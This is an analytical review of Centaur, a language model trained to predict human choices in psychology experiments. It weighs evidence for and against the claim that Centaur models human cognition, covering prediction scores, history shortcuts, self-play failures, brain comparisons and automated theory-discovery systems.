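A learner's target can also be a mind. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. They present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) reply that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Researchers have now run many of the tests that someone assessing Centaur would want, and some of the results conflict.

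### Choices, process or person

Binz and colleagues built a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text. The text for one experiment describes two slot machines, B and C, then records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and so on.

The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. They kept its parameters fixed and added small trainable parts, called adapters, which increased its size by 0.15%. They trained the adapters only to predict the participants' responses.

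The target could be the choices, the process behind them or the person who makes them. Centaur has little chance of learning about the person, because it receives only the text of one session for each person. Binz and colleagues hope to add details such as age and personality traits.

If the target is people's choices, the ability standard is natural, and Centaur only has to predict well in new cases to meet it. But Binz and colleagues call Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition", which sounds like a claim about the process behind those choices. If the target is that process, good predictions are only evidence that Centaur has a concept of it. A stricter standard such as Freeborn's would require some part of Centaur to work as a model of how people reach their choices.

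### How well the predictions match

Centaur gives each option a probability. Its score for each choice is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the participant chose. A probability of 90% scores 0.11, 50% scores 0.69 and 10% scores 2.30, so lower is better. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest, then on experiments that weren't in Psych-101.

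| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The cognitive models are conventional theories written as formulas, such as one that raises its estimate of a slot machine's value after each win. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments that had such a model. A model that always gave the actual choice a probability of 64% would match Centaur's score of 0.44, while one that always gave it 57% would score 0.56.

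The comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that psychologists normally fit such a model to each participant, whereas Binz and colleagues used one set of parameters for everybody. For the task with three slot machines, they took the parameters from an experiment with two. The resulting score of 0.98 is barely better than the 1.10 for guessing, but a model fitted to three machines might do much better.

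Centaur's own results on new experiments are still impressive. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets, so a shortcut tied to the word "spaceship" would have failed. The change to three machines is less demanding than it sounds, because Psych-101 includes experiments with two machines and with more than three. Logical reasoning was a new domain. Centaur also clearly beat Llama on five of six further experiments that Binz and colleagues tried.

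### How much comes from earlier choices

People don't always answer the same question in the same way, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Binz and colleagues estimated this limit for two experiments, and Centaur exceeded their estimate. The estimate assumes that every choice is independent, while Centaur also uses the participant's earlier choices. When they made Centaur predict each choice separately, it only matched the cognitive models.

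In those two experiments, then, Centaur's advantage came from the participant's history. This could be legitimate, since earlier choices can reveal what someone likes. But they also reveal simple habits, such as pressing the same key again, which may have little to do with the task.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the task from the history. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text contained no task, but did worse than those models on other tasks when the researchers removed the history.

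Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text in three ways, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best:

- With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- With the instructions replaced by an order to answer J every time, it again beat them on all four.
- With everything removed except the list of keys pressed, it beat them on two.

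Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The last result is good evidence that it can do a lot with habits alone. The order to answer J is a weaker test, because the text then showed a participant pressing other keys. Anyone asked to predict that participant's choices would soon conclude that the participant was ignoring the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions in every comparison, so it makes some use of them, or at least of text resembling its training data.

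A clearer test would change the instructions and leave out the history. If the text said that the participant wanted to lose as many points as possible, someone who understood the task would expect different choices, starting with the first informed one.

### Letting the model choose for itself

Predicting the next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose a participant presses B 55 times and then C 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it played by itself after that first B, it would press B forever.

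Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play, feeding its own choices back into the text. In one experiment, the horizon task, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

The researchers also tested Centaur on the two-step task. A participant picks one of two spaceships, flies to a planet, and asks an alien there for treasure. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. Suppose ship V makes a rare trip to planet S and the participant finds treasure. Someone who just repeats what worked will take V again, while someone who plans will switch to the other ship, because it usually goes to S. Some people mostly repeat, others mostly plan, and many do both. Across runs, Centaur showed a similar spread of strategies.

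Namazova and colleagues got less favourable results. In their first task, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 choices. Centaur, which is Llama trained on human choices, predicted choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less well to the swap when it played by itself. In some runs it never changed machine. This contrast is striking, even though the researchers compared both models with simulated choices from a standard learning formula for this task, not with real people's choices.

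They also repeated the horizon task. People explore more with six choices left than with one, but Centaur didn't. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that it explored as people do, but the two research groups measured different things, and a model can match an average without responding to what the experimenter changed. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in Psych-101, Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

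### Superhuman memory and speed

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur faced no severe tests and behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. According to a press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits and respond in 1 millisecond. Most people can repeat about seven digits, and nobody can respond to a signal in a millisecond.

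Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, so Centaur had examples of people forgetting digits. It apparently learned how well people recall lists of ordinary length without learning that memory has a limit. This is strong evidence against the claim that it models the process, because a limit on memory would apply to longer lists too. This failure matters less for predicting choices in ordinary experiments, which don't require people to remember 256 digits.

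Binz and colleagues' response-time evidence doesn't refute this criticism. People take longer to choose when they are less certain, and Centaur's uncertainty about each choice accounted for response times better than Llama's or the cognitive models' did. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reply that any model with accurate choice probabilities would get this result. They are right that the result is no evidence of how Centaur arrives at a choice, but it is still a correct prediction about something Centaur wasn't trained on.

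### The comparison with brain activity

Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur's internal activity could predict the brain activity of 94 people doing the two-step task. They fitted a linear predictor for each person and brain region on two blocks of scans and tested it on a third. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer they compared, although Centaur's training had used no brain data.

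The predictions were best for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press the keys. As Binz and colleagues acknowledge, Centaur may do well there simply because it predicts which key participants will press. In a second test, in which people read sentences, training raised the correlation by only 0.007.

Like a probe, this method can show that information is present but not that Centaur uses it. Da Pelo and colleagues gave ordinary language models an example and asked them to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions. They report that the answers also correlated highly with real scans. This is a useful warning about correlations, but it doesn't repeat the original test. Knowing which regions are usually most active is easier than predicting how each one changes from moment to moment.

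### Phenomenal and explanatory models

A phenomenal model captures a target's inputs and outputs, while an explanatory model also captures the mechanism that connects them. A tide table is a phenomenal model, since a sailor can rely on it without knowing that the Moon affects tides.

Orr and colleagues place Centaur among the phenomenal models. They compare it with ACT-R and Soar, two long-standing computer models of the mind with explicit parts for memory and decision. Neither allows memories to become easier to recall over time. Centaur's design would fit data showing that pattern as readily as it fits real data, so it rules out nothing about how people remember.

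Binz and colleagues have a partial answer. In a study of economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy, but an artificial agent's with only 35%. So the trained model does distinguish human behaviour from at least one alternative. But Orr and colleagues object to the design, because a model of the same design could have learned the artificial agent's behaviour just as well from different data.

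They also point out that Llama has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101. This overstates the problem, because the adapters have only about ten per choice. Even so, storing the adapters takes roughly 1.7 billion bits (105 million numbers at 16 bits each), while a plain list of the choices at 5 bits each would take 53 million bits. Centaur therefore doesn't obviously pass Freeborn's compression test. But it can't simply have memorised the answers, since it predicts new participants, and the adapters may contain much less information than their size suggests.

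Da Pelo and colleagues tried to measure how far Centaur's mechanism matches the human one. They listed four features of how people do the two-step task. They gave Centaur credit for keeping information available between the first choice and the result, but not for learning step by step, planning with the routes or having a limited memory. With the weights they assigned to these features, Centaur scored 0.17 out of 1 for mechanism, against 0.96 for matching human performance.

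The zero for planning seems premature. Da Pelo and colleagues base it on Centaur having no explicit representation of the routes, but the Othello network's representation of the board wasn't explicit either, and researchers found it only when they looked for it. Their other main result is also doubtful. Five language models without Centaur's training scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on the two-step task, close to Centaur's 0.51. But the models could look up information about the rewards, including the reward on the current trial. When the researchers removed this information, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing. The models may have been working backwards from a reward the participant hadn't yet received.

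A phenomenal model can still be evidence of what is possible. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it actually does. One of their examples is Thomas Schelling's model of a segregated city, in which counters on a grid move if too few neighbours are like them. Mild preferences were enough to produce segregation. This refuted the idea that only strong prejudice could do it, though it didn't show how real cities became segregated. Similarly, Centaur is evidence that a system can produce a human-like mixture of repeating and planning without anyone building in a separate mechanism for each.

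### Programs that search for theories

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve an explicit theory. Participants chose between two products rated by four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule didn't, and found that people had sided with the best expert against the majority. A human-readable theory that blends the two strategies predicted the choices as well as Centaur did.

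In 2026, some of Centaur's makers worked with one of its critics to automate the whole search for psychological theories. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, AutoCog, in which language models write competing theories as short programs. The models then design an experiment for which two theories predict different results, recruit people online to take part, and replace the theory that does worse. AutoCog judges theories by the behaviour they generate, a test that Centaur had trouble with.

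AutoCog ran ten experiments on the product task with 250 people. Its best theory's typical error in predicting how many people would choose each product fell from about 30 percentage points to 10. One theory it found says that people weight each expert by

weight = (accuracy)^k,

where k differs from person to person. Suppose only the 90% expert recommends product A, and the 80% and 70% experts recommend B. With k = 0, every expert counts equally and B wins by 2 to 1. With k = 1, B wins by 1.5 to 0.9. With k = 10, A wins by 0.35 to 0.14, because the best expert outweighs the other two together. One formula therefore covers three strategies that psychologists had treated as separate.

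A judge can draw conclusions from this theory that they can't get from Centaur, such as that someone with a high k will often go against the majority. For a second version of the task, which used ratings on a scale, AutoCog generated a theory in which each extra point matters less than the one before. Jagadish and colleagues confirmed the theory's distinctive predictions in a new preregistered study.

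But an explicit theory isn't necessarily explanatory. The same run produced a second theory, in which people switch between two strategies from one choice to the next. The two theories describe different processes, and ten experiments hadn't ruled out either.

Explicit theories can also become hard to read. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, built a similar system called Auto-Psych. It beat the leading theories in three areas, including how people judge whether a series of coin flips looks random. Its best theory of coin flips has 17 parameters for the whole group and 6 more for each person, while the most complex earlier theory they tested has 7 in total. They found that much of this complexity was needed to fit the data, though a theory with that many parameters starts to resemble a very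 small version of Centaur.

### Verdicts on Centaur

Centaur has learned a great deal about what people choose, but the case that it models how they choose is weak. There is least evidence about what happens inside it. Researchers could look for internal activity that represents how often ship V flies to planet M, and alter it to represent V as rarely flying there. If Centaur then predicted that planners who had found treasure on M would take the other ship, it would be using a representation of the routes.

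That still wouldn't show that people plan in the same way. To test this, a judge could use a finding cited by Da Pelo and colleagues that people plan less when they have to remember something else at the same time. A model of the human process should show the same shift when the text mentions the extra task, without having trained on any such experiment.

| Standard | Verdict | Result that would change it |
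|---|---|---|
| Ability | Met for predicting choices in ordinary experiments; not met for acting like a participant | Playing alone, it adapts to swapped odds and explores as people do |
| Inferential role | Not shown | With no history to copy, its predictions change correctly when the participant's goal changes |
| Recombination | Partly met, for new stories and numbers of options | It fails on new combinations of familiar stories and tasks once the history is removed |
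| Representation | Unknown | Altering its representation of the routes changes every prediction that depends on them, and no others |
| Model of the target | Not met for the process | It plans less under an extra memory task and forgets long lists of digits, without training on either |
| Grounding | Weak, because it reads descriptions of what participants saw | People given only Centaur's text make the same choices as the original participants |
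| Conscious grasp | Unknown | None, as there is no agreed test |
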